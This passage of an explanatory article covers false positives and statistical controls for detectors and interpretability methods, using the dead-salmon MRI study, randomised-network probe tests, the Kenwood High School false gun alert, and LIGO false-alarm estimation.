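A well-known warning about missing controls comes from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and gave it the task of judging their emotions. A standard analysis found locations in its brain whose activity seemed related to the task, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 1,000 locations at the 5 per cent level produces about 50 false positives. A detector that scans many windows eventually finds a false match for the same reason.

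Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same weakness and should treat explanations as statistical claims. They propose measuring how well an explanation fits the trained network, then repeating the entire analysis on B randomised versions. If T is the fit on the trained network and T_b the fit on version b, the p-value is

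$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of versions with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

A small p-value means that randomised networks rarely produce such a good fit. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Méloux and colleagues tested this on probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised versions. Much of this information is already present in the words and survives random processing, so comparing a probe with random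 guessing overstates what the network has learned.

Comparison with a randomised network can also support a claim about what a network has learned. Méloux and colleagues used a different model's activations for place names to predict where the places are. As a control, they randomised the model's layers but kept its trained word representations. Predictions from the trained model's final layers were significantly better than those from the control. This control tests what the layers add to the word representations, while randomising everything tests what training adds overall, so researchers need to report which control they used.

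Randomised controls can't solve every problem that Méloux and colleagues identify. Several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, especially if it has two pathways that can each produce the same answer. In the dumbbell example, network D would recognise a held dumbbell from either the dumbbell or the arm, so an explanation that mentions only one would fit photographs of held dumbbells perfectly. Testing each object separately would show that both matter.

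### Which uses survive

Olah and colleagues argue in *Feature Visualization* that visualisation can separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs that activate a dumbbell unit might all show a gym, whether or not the gym contributes to the activation. Optimising an image to activate the unit favours whatever raises the activation.

Olah and colleagues also show how to test the resulting hypothesis. One unit's picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward-curving edges. When they optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. Photographs from the data set that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The same method revealed a unit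 that responded to cats, foxes and cars. They acknowledge that random combinations of units also often produce pictures that seem meaningful, though less often than single units do. A meaningful picture is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that unit to represent one concept.

Experiments with people show that the pictures contain useful information. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked participants which of two photographs would strongly activate a group of units in Inception-V1. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing optimised images and 92 per cent after seeing photographs that strongly activated the same units. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The two photographs in each question came from opposite extremes of activation, so the results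 don't show how well people can predict ordinary responses.

If a dumbbell and an arm always appear together, photographs alone can't separate a network's response to one from its response to the other. This is why interventions, such as adding noise to a single feature, matter. When Singla and Feizi added noise to one feature of the category "wok", a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on that category fell by 46 percentage points. Noise on one feature of "desk" lowered accuracy on "desk" by only 8 points. A visualisation of either feature would not have shown how large its effect was.

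Visualisation therefore remains useful for finding possible features and suspicious associations, as long as someone then tests them. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend it for exploration but not for confirmation, and Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their statistical requirements. An outside auditor has less reason to rely on the pictures, because a developer could alter them with almost no effect on the network's accuracy.

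## How far can a visual detector's report be trusted, and what checks help?

The probability that an alarm is correct depends on the detector's error rates and on how often its target is present. If the detector examines a huge number of images and very few contain the target, nearly all its alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is tiny.

### Base rates

A network of 1,000 cameras, each supplying five frames a second, produces 432 million frames a day. A detector that raises one false alarm per 10 million frames would raise about 43 a day on this network, or 15,768 a year. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

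$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{real})\,P(\text{real})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{real})\,P(\text{real}) + P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{not real})\,P(\text{not real})}$$

Suppose the detector looks for guns, and one real gun a year appears in front of one camera for 20 seconds, or 100 frames. If the detector recognises it in 90 per cent of those frames, it raises 90 correct alarms and 15,768 false ones that year, so an alarm has a 0.57 per cent chance of being real. Security staff deal with incidents, though, and the 90 correct alarms all come from a single incident. If each false alarm is a separate incident, only one incident in 15,769 is real.

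The alarm is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of a gun by 0.9/0.0000001, or nine million. But before the alarm, the odds against a gun in a given frame were about 1.6 billion to one.

The next table shows how rare false alarms must be before staff can trust an alarm without checking it. The figures are for a detector that faces one real incident a year and always catches it.

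| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Share of incidents that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 million frames | 15,768 | 0.006% |
| 1 per billion frames | 158 | 0.6% |
| 1 per 100 billion frames | 1.6 | 39% |

One remedy is to require a match in several frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, three false matches in a row would occur on this network about once in six billion years. But many false alarms come from an object that stays in view, so the errors are not independent. If an object that looks like a gun in one frame has a 90 per cent chance of doing so in the next, 81 per cent of the false alarms, or about 35 of the 43 a day, would still pass a three-frame rule. Waiting longer helps more with a moving object, which the camera sees from new angles, than with a shadow on a wall. It also delays the response and can miss a gun that is visible only briefly.

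### A snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a gun-detection system flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. The system, from Omnilert, analyses video from the schools' existing cameras. Police searched him and found only an empty bag of crisps nearby, according to Tsui and Sottile's CNN report, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*.

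The detector made this error on a real object, not on noise. Accounts differ on what it responded to. According to The Banner, a local news outlet, a company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded that the detector responded to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, which held something that extended slightly beyond the fingers. Running the detector again on the same footage, first with the bag covered and then with the hand covered, could help settle this.

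The police response had a different cause. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
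| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The principal had not noticed that staff had cancelled the alert, and police pointed guns at a student over it. Omnilert told CNN that the process "functioned as intended", with rapid human verification, which fairly describes only the first two minutes.

The Banner also reports the inspector general's finding that the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1 per cent of which required alerting the police. That is an average of at least two alerts a day over less than three years. The district says it has over 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general says 9,500. If we assume the system examines five frames a second from each camera, there were hundreds of millions of frames for every alert. The rate per frame would then be far lower than in the first row of the table above, but staff would still have to deal with false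 alarms almost every day.

The 1 per cent figure doesn't measure how many alerts were correct. Staff may have notified the police about objects that were not guns, and the figure can't include guns that the system failed to detect. The district says it has shown a county councilman examples of the system helping to prevent bad outcomes, but those examples don't show how often its alerts are correct.

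The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias because the software considers objects and not a person's race. The student is Black, and the student's grandfather still disputes the finding. Software that receives no information about race can still make more errors for one group than another, for example if its training images showed some skin tones less often or in poorer light. Testing for that requires comparing false-alarm rates between groups under similar conditions.

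A school can also miss a weapon for reasons unrelated to the detector's accuracy. Education Week (2026) describes two shootings at a Dallas school with metal detectors at an entrance. In 2024, a student walked through the detectors and later shot a classmate. The school police attributed the security failure to human error. A year later, a student let an armed classmate in through a locked side door.

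### Measuring false alarms on data without signals

Astronomers who search for gravitational waves have an unusually good way to measure false alarms. These waves are tiny distortions of space, produced for instance when two black holes merge. The LIGO observatory records them with two detectors in the United States, about 3,000 kilometres apart. A wave travels at the speed of light, so it reaches both detectors within about 10 milliseconds of each other. If software shifts one recording by more than that and searches the pair again, the two signals from a real wave no longer line up, so any match must come from noise.

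These shifted recordings, called time slides, preserve the real noise of each detector, including glitches. Glitches are brief disturbances that can occur several times a minute. Each shift gives a new pairing of the recordings, so ten days of data with 1,000 shifts provide 27 years of background. The same glitches recur many times in this background, so it is less informative than 27 years of new recordings.

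The search then compares each candidate's score R with the scores in this background:

$$\text{FAR}(R) = \frac{\text{number of background events scoring at least } R}{\text{duration of the background}}$$

Here FAR, the false-alarm rate, is measured per unit of time instead of per input. If three events in 10,000 years of background score as high as the candidate, the rate is one per 3,333 years. The chance that noise alone produces such an event in a half-year search is then about 0.015 per cent.

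Estimating very low false-alarm rates still requires either a long background or an extrapolation. *Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning* (2025) describes a search that fits a straight line to the tail of the background scores and uses it to estimate rates below one per two months. These estimates assume that the tail continues along that line, which nobody has observed directly.

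Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional neural networks*, explained why a network's confidence can't replace this measurement. Their training set had three examples with a simulated signal for every example of noise alone, whereas real recordings contain hardly any signals. Suppose a classifier trained on this mixture is calibrated and gives an example a 99 per cent probability of containing a signal, which is odds of 99 to 1. The mixture alone gives odds of 3 to 1, so the evidence in the example raises the odds by a factor of 33. If only one real window in a million contains a signal, the correct probability for a window with equally strong evidence is about 0.003 per cent.

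An overall false-positive rate isn't enough either, because it gives every reported event the same significance, faint or very strong. Gebhard and colleagues also warn against multiplying the error rate per window by the number of windows per hour, because the windows overlap and a detector's output may switch between yes and no several times within a fraction of a second. They grouped such outputs into separate reports and counted a report as correct only if it fell within 0.05 seconds of a simulated signal.

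With this method, Gebhard and colleagues' network found about 89 per cent of the simulated signals added to real LIGO recordings and made a false report every 19.5 minutes, or 74 a day. The paper's conclusion instead gives 86 per cent and one false report every 40 minutes. Two settings can be adjusted to find more signals, but this also produces more false reports. At the time, astronomers had confirmed ten black-hole mergers. The team therefore recommended using the network to quickly flag moments for closer study, not to claim detections.

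Neural searches have since come into regular use. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity*, report that their network Aframe contributed to 23 public alerts during the most recent observing run. Template-based searches also found all 23. This agreement makes the candidates more credible, but it provides little evidence of how well Aframe would detect signals that the templates miss.

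A measured false-alarm rate applies only while the noise stays the same, and Gebhard and colleagues point out that LIGO's noise changes from hour to hour. They also used gradient ascent to turn recordings of noise into inputs that their network classified as signals. Some of the changes were small and looked nothing like a gravitational wave, and one input classified as a signal was exactly zero at the moment of the supposed signal. A false-alarm rate measured on real noise already includes any such inputs that occur naturally, but the rate could rise if a change in the detector made them more common.

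A single camera has no equivalent of the time slide, so someone has to check that the test footage contains no guns. Establishing a low false-alarm rate also takes a great deal of footage. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent frames, one can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Establishing a rate of one per 100 billion frames would take 300 billion frames, which is nearly two years of footage from all of the network's 1,000 cameras. Even that would not be enough, because consecutive frames are far from independent.

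### Why success on white noise doesn't carry over to clutter

Real scenes contain edges, repeated shapes and objects that share parts with the target, and these can match a large template much better than white noise does.

Enlarging the bar template from the nine-pixel example to 48 by 48 pixels gives a bright band 16 pixels wide between two dark ones. A perfect bar with the same contrast as white noise scores 48 standard deviations above the noise average. A simple edge, such as the side of a door, might make the left third of the patch dark and the rest bright. At the same contrast, this edge scores 22.6 standard deviations, almost half as much as the bar. A threshold of 10 standard deviations would almost never produce a false alarm on white noise, but every edge of this kind would exceed it. An edge with twice the contrast scores nearly as high as the original bar.

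Zhan, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The response of the Convolutional Neural Network to the transient noise*, trained a network to separate simulated black-hole signals from Gaussian noise, then tested it on three types of simulated glitch absent from its training data. The network rejected most of the glitches. Its false-alarm rate was close to the rate on plain noise for two types, but much higher for the third, a vibration that starts suddenly and fades away. When a glitch's frequency fell within the range of the training signals, the network could misclassify it as a signal more than 30 per cent of the time.

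A further experiment by Zhan and colleagues suggests why. They filtered real signal shapes to leave only a narrow band of frequencies, from 30 to 60 hertz, and the network still accepted 91.4 per cent of these fragments as signals. A network that accepts a fragment of its target is also likely to accept other things that contain a similar fragment, much as a classifier that needs only a few pixels of a photograph may find similar pixels elsewhere. Training on plain noise had not required the network to detect the whole signal.

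Real noise from gravitational-wave detectors shows the same contrast between noise and clutter. *Improving gravitational wave search sensitivity with TIER* (2025) reports that the highest-scoring false events are mostly glitches in searches for heavy black holes, but come from Gaussian noise in searches for lighter ones. A test on Gaussian noise alone would therefore miss the main source of serious errors in searches for heavy black holes. Gupta and colleagues train Aframe on real recordings for this reason.

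### Blank, scrambled and reversed inputs

Testing a detector on blank and scrambled frames, like those in the study of illusory faces, is a quick and easy way to check whether it has a default answer or responds to texture alone. But a detector could pass both tests and still report a gun at Kenwood, because the hand and the bag formed an intact arrangement that may have resembled one.

A more demanding control keeps as much of the target as possible while removing what defines it. Merging black holes produce a wave whose frequency rises, so playing the recording backwards keeps the same frequencies but makes them fall. Gupta and colleagues include reversed signals among their examples of non-signals, along with signals they silenced in one of the two detectors. These examples train the network to reject recordings that have the right frequencies in the wrong order or a signal in only one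 detector.

Zhan and colleagues similarly turned signals upside down and labelled them as noise. This raised by about 5 per cent the share of fading vibrations that the network correctly rejected, but slightly lowered the share for the other two types of glitch. For a gun detector, the corresponding examples would be images of phones, umbrellas and snack bags held like guns. Images used for training can no longer serve as an independent test, so developers need new ones to measure whether the detector has learned anything general.

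### Thresholds for the number of comparisons

A threshold has to account for every window, size and frame that the detector searches, as well as less obvious choices, such as running two scoring methods and keeping the better result. *MADGRAV* (2026) describes another search of LIGO data, which ranks each event in two ways and uses the more favourable rank. In most of the data, this gave 1.86 to 1.97 times as many false alarms as one ranking alone, close to the doubling expected from two independent searches. The search corrects for this increase.

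The strictest correction divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of comparisons. If a 5 per cent chance of any false report is acceptable across a million windows, each window may have a false-alarm probability of at most 0.00000005. If the noise is normally distributed, this requires a score 5.33 standard deviations above the noise mean.

Balanov and colleagues recommend a less strict rule for picking particles in cryo-EM, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false reports among all reports. The standard procedure calculates for each window the probability p that noise would score at least as high, sorts these values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which

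$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Here m is the number of windows and q is the acceptable share of false reports. The software then reports the first k windows. If m is a million, q is 5 per cent and the 1,000th value is 0.00005, the condition holds and the software can report all 1,000 windows, since noise alone would account for only about 50 of them. The threshold in this example is 3.89 standard deviations. About 87 per cent of real particles whose scores average 5 would pass it, compared with 37 per cent under the stricter rule.

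The gain depends on having many real objects to find. If there is at most one gun in a million windows, k stays close to 1 and the two rules are almost equally strict. Both rules need correct values of p, which come from a model or a measurement of the background. Balanov and colleagues warn that methods of this kind are often tailored to well-specified statistical models. If the model assumes white noise but the image contains door frames, the calculated p for a door frame may be billions of times too small.

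Controlling the number of false particles also doesn't remove the selection bias in those that remain.

### Confirmation on data not used for selection

Checking a detection against data that played no part in choosing it removes selection bias. In the nine-pixel example, about 17 of 1,000 noise patches score above 9. If someone photographs the same 17 places again, with fresh noise, the new scores average zero and most likely none of them passes 9. Real bars would average 18 again. The method fails when the second photograph shares the cause of the error, for example when a door frame triggered the detection and appears in both photographs.

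The same principle applies when researchers fit the scoring method itself. *MADGRAV* divides the data in two and scores each half with a model fitted only on the other, so no model scores an event it learned from. *A Neural Network-Based Search for Unmodeled Transients in LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's Third Observing Run* (2024) describes a weaker arrangement. To reduce false alarms, its search added a second model, trained on about 1,000 years of background from the same time slides used to calculate the false-alarm rate. If those years remained in the calculation, the rate could be somewhat too low, because the model had learned to reject those events.

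That search also shows the limits of requiring two detectors to agree. In a test on 10,000 years of background, many of the serious false alarms came from similar-looking glitches that happened to occur in both detectors within about 50 milliseconds of each other. The search examined only 50 milliseconds at a time, so it couldn't tell these pairs from real signals without information from outside that window. Agreement, which is strong evidence when errors are rare and varied, is weaker when both instruments often produce the same kind of error.

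In cryo-EM, agreement between two halves of the data is no protection if the same picker chose the particles in both. Several other safeguards act on the choice itself:

- Blurring the template removes its fine detail before picking. Selected noise can then reproduce only a blurred template, so this limits the bias without removing it.
- Picking with a general blob shape avoids any assumption about a particular molecule. The software sorts the blobs into classes and can use their averages as templates for a second round. Balanov and colleagues expect a bias towards coarse, round features, and expect such methods to fail when the images are too noisy.
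- Some newer methods skip picking and calculate the structure directly from whole micrographs, treating the positions of the molecules as unknown. In principle, this avoids selection bias altogether.

Microscopists can also leave part of the molecule out of the template. If that part still appears in the reconstruction, it can't have come from the template and probably came from the images. The omitted part should lie well away from the rest of the molecule, because smooth noise can blur the template slightly beyond its edges.

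A detection from a camera can be checked against a view from another angle. Running a second network on the same frame is a weaker check, because both networks receive the same misleading picture and may have learned from similar photographs.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to detect when a system receives images unlike those it was built for. In 2018, Sun and Lampert developed a test called KS(conf) that does this using the confidence values of a whole batch of images. In their example, a network correctly labels a photograph "ski" but labels it "shovel" when it is turned upside down, as would happen if someone mounted the camera the wrong way round.

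The test first records the network's confidence on a set of ordinary images. It then replaces each new confidence value with the share of those ordinary images that had a lower one. If nothing has changed, the resulting values z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a batch of m images, sorted by value, the test measures the largest departure from an even spread:

$$D = \max_{k}\,\max\Big\{z_{(k)} - \frac{k-1}{m},\ \frac{k}{m} - z_{(k)}\Big\}$$

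It issues a warning if D exceeds approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(\alpha/2)}{2m}}$$

where α is the acceptable chance of a false warning. For α = 1 per cent, the limit is 0.16 with 100 images and 0.05 with 1,000. Larger batches can therefore reveal smaller changes, such as a dirty lens or a new type of camera that makes every answer slightly less confident.

But a single strange frame in a batch of 1,000 can change D by only about 0.001, so the test would almost never detect it. Sun and Lampert acknowledge that confidence values generally can't identify individual suspicious images with certainty. Their method instead shows the operator a few images whose confidence values fall in the range that has become unexpectedly common.

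The test has its own base-rate problem. The network of 1,000 cameras fills 432,000 batches of 1,000 frames every day, so a 1 per cent error rate would produce 4,320 false alarms a day. Reducing this rate, α, to one in 10 million would bring that down to about one every 23 days, while raising the limit only from 0.05 to 0.09. Sun and Lampert note that people tend to ignore or switch off a test that gives too many false alarms.

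These experiments used image classifiers, so they don't give a rejection rate for a current object detector. A detector may report nothing in most frames, and a monitoring system would first need to define which score represents a frame.

A system that rejects images one at a time needs a threshold to apply to each. Bitterwolf and colleagues' thresholds, which accepted 95 per cent of ordinary photographs, still let through many unrelated ones. Applied to every frame in the camera network, such a threshold would set aside 5 per cent of ordinary frames, or 21.6 million a day, far too many for people to check. Applied only to frames that have already raised an alarm, it would add no work but could discard frames that show real guns.

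Even a perfect filter for inputs that differ from the training data might not have stopped the alert at Kenwood. A teenager holding a snack bag outside a school is an ordinary sight for a school camera, and the error may have come from a misleading shape in that familiar scene.

### Human review

A human reviewer can use knowledge that the detector lacks, for example that football practice has just ended, but the base rate still limits what review can achieve. If a reviewer wrongly confirms one false alarm in 20, the 43 a day in the example would still lead to about two unjustified calls to the police every day. A second reviewer who made independent errors would reduce this to about one every nine days, but two people looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as video from the seconds before and after the alert,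 should help more than asking for another opinion on the same frame.

Soon after the Kenwood incident, The Banner reported that, according to a company spokesperson, Omnilert's own monitoring team had reviewed an image of "what appeared to be a firearm". That review didn't stop the false alarm, but the district's staff then looked at the alert and cancelled it. A single case can't show how often either group is right or how often reviewers dismiss a real weapon.

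The later failure came from how the system distributed its messages. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The district says most recipients get such notifications only for awareness, but nothing physically prevented them from acting on one. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in like this on a phone could miss the message cancelling the alert.

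The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. At Kenwood, eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report. The review was fast enough to prevent the police response, but its result did not reach the person who acted on the alert.
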